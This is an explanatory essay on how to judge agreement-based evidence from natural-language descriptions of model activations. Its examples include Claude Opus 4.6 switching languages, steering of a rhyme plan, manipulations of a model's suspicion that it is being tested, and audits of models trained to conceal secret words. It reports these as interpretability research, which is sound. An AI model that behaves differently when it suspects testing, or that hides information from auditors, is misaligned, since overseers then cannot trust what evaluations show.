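In philosophy, the *variety-of-evidence thesis* holds that varied evidence supports a claim more than repeated evidence of one kind. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who also proved the result about coherence, showed that two reports from one source can sometimes be stronger evidence than one report from each of two sources.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always answers yes-or-no questions correctly. Otherwise it answers yes 20% of the time, whatever the truth. The table shows the likelihood ratio for two yes answers to the same question.

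| An unreliable model | Both answers from one model | One answer from each of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a new answer each time | 7.25 | 5.06 |
| Repeats its first answer | 2.25 | 5.06 |

In the first row, an unreliable model would answer yes twice only 4% of the time. Two yes answers are therefore evidence that the model is reliable, which makes both answers more credible. When the answers come from two different models, one model's answer is not evidence about whether the other is reliable.

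The advantage disappears in the second row, because an unreliable model's second answer always matches its first. Language models are usually closer to this case, since many of their errors are systematic. It is then better to ask a different model, if that model does not share the error.

According to Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account of robustness, a new test adds support for a claim if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. For example, once shuffling multiple-choice options has ruled out a preference for one position, fifty more shuffles add almost nothing. A new context is therefore useful if a rival explanation predicts a different result there than the claim does.

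### "Russian" before "vodka"

Researchers can rule out rival explanations one at a time, as in the case where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, so the verbalizer might have written "Russian" because it associates the two. But the descriptions mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka", where the activations could not depend on that word. In a second check, which tested the model's reply rather than the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model still replied in Russian, so the word "vodka" had not caused the switch.

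The descriptions were supposed to report the model's assumption about the user's language, and neither check changed that assumption. The comparison with the four transcripts in which the model switched to other languages came closer, because a verbalizer that tended to mention Russian would have mentioned it there too.

The faulty training examples then provided evidence from a very different method, as Campbell and Fiske recommend. The researchers had predicted this specific defect before they found it. A large training set contains many oddities, so a vaguer prediction would have been easy to confirm by chance. Retraining the model without those examples would most directly test whether they caused the switching.

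### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by editing it and putting the result back into the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model usually wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

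They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The NLA's reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gave the direction of the edit. They added this direction to the real activation $h$ at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

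The edit worked about half the time. At higher strengths "rabbit" disappeared, but fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation completely with the reconstruction of the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. In that model the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the failures in Opus may come from reading the wrong layer.

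Another explanation is that the edit made the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context, whether or not it had a plan. The researchers addressed this in a second experiment, in which the edit did not name the answer they wanted. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt and added the resulting direction at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than after they added a random direction, and it always answered with a number.

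This result is harder to explain as a bias towards particular words. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through the public version of the model.

Both experiments show that the edited parts of the descriptions correspond to something that affects the model's output, but they do not validate the rest of a description. In the rhyme example, the descriptions also referred to a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet." The experiments also do not show how descriptions respond when the model's plan changes. Testing that would require changing the plan and then describing the new activation. Concept injection is a similar test of a model's reports about itself.

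### Raising and lowering the suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried three changes that should raise or lower a model's suspicion that it was being tested.

| Manipulation | Expected effect on suspicion | Share of transcripts with a mention of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of ordinary use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions |
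| Adding or subtracting an activation pattern for being tested | Higher or lower | Moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting the user's prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Lower or unchanged on all 11 evaluations |

One realistic rewrite turned an exam question about identifying a compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it in the laboratory. Several of the differences between the original and rewritten versions were small enough to be chance. On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never expressed the suspicion in its own words.

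Each manipulation leaves open a different alternative explanation. Evaluations differ from ordinary use in subject and style, and a rewrite changes the style along with the realism, so the descriptions could reflect artificial prose, as Šekrst and Geld object. Adding an activation pattern avoids that problem, but the researchers obtained the pattern by comparing prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. The verbalizer may therefore have been describing the idea of a test without the model believing it was in one. The three results together are better evidence than three rewrites would have been, because none of these alternatives easily explains all three.

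The researchers counted a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions mentioned the claim. This is the opposite of requiring the claim to recur, and it suits a claim that appears rarely, such as one that would appear in 5% of descriptions if true and 0.1% if false, independently each time.

| Mentions required out of 50 | Transcripts counted if true | Transcripts counted if false |
|---|---|---|
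| 1 | 92% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 46% | 0.002% |
| 25 | Practically none | Practically none |

Requiring two or three mentions seems to remove nearly all the false alarms and a moderate number of true detections, but real false alarms are not independent. The two coding sessions that the rule counted were about designing evaluations, so their descriptions could easily mention evaluations many times. A stricter rule might still have counted those two and missed some transcripts in which the model was suspicious.

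Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' measure can indicate which of two conditions produces more suspicion, a form of the relative validity that Campbell and Fiske had in mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their threshold as arbitrary and do not interpret the percentages as probabilities. A count of 20% of transcripts does not mean the model thought it was being tested 20% of the time.

### The same text with different secrets

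Models with concealed words allow a cleaner comparison because researchers know each model's secret word and can keep the text the same. Torrielli and colleagues gave identical prompts to the moon, ship and snow models. The table shows how often descriptions named a secret word for each original model.

| Original model | Own word | Either of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
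| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The last column is a *negative control*, a measurement of how often a claim appears where it should not. The first column is informative only in comparison with it, because naming a word at 12% of tokens would mean little if the descriptions named the other words just as often.

The control rules out text inversion, in which a describing model guesses or rewrites the nearby text. For Gemma-3-12B, the descriptions at the same token of one prompt asking for the secret word suggested the "name of the celestial body" for the moon model, the "opposite of a boat" for the ship model, and words about snow, ice and weather for the snow model.

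All three descriptions also began by calling the text a quiz, a word puzzle or something similar. An auditor who kept only what they shared would have kept the format and discarded the secrets.

The comparison with other secret words can also show whether a change to an NLA has improved it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for naming secret words, which could have taught it only to mention more nouns. On models it had not trained on, it named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%, while mentions of the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. The NLA had therefore become better at telling the models apart.

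### Checking an agreement signal

Anyone who wants to rely on agreement for a particular kind of claim can measure what it is worth:

1. Label a small sample. Choose claims of the kind in question, decide which contexts to compare, and check each claim against an outside source before looking at how often it recurs.
2. Measure recurrence separately for true and false claims. Suppose 30 of 60 true claims recur and 24 of 120 false ones do. The rates are 50% and 20%, so recurrence has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 3.9.
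3. Hold specificity and difficulty fixed. Compare details with details and hard questions with hard questions, since themes and easy answers may be both more accurate and more likely to recur.
4. Measure how often each claim appears on unrelated inputs. Discount a claim like "book" that appears almost everywhere, even if it happens to be true in the case at hand.
5. Change the fact and keep everything else the same. Edit a date in a document, ask about a similar word with a different number of letters, or alter the model's activations. Make an equally large change that leaves the fact alone as well, because rewording by itself can change an answer.

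Even if none of the 120 false claims in the sample recurred in every context, the true share of false claims that do could still be about 2.5%, so the sample would not support a likelihood ratio above about 40. The result also applies only to the model, settings and kind of claim in the sample, so a researcher who retrains the model or changes the temperature needs to measure again.

The first three steps are impossible when nobody can label the claims of interest as true or false. Researchers can still do the fourth, because they can count how often a claim appears on unrelated inputs without knowing whether it is true. They can sometimes do part of the fifth by changing something that ought to affect the hidden fact, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and checking whether the claim changes as expected. They can also plant known secrets in other models and measure recurrence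 there, but the result may not apply to beliefs or feelings.

For a claim such as "this model enjoys poetry", even the partial test is hard to design. A researcher could make the poems worse and see whether the model reports enjoyment less often. But a model that had only learned how people talk about bad poems would change its reports in the same way.
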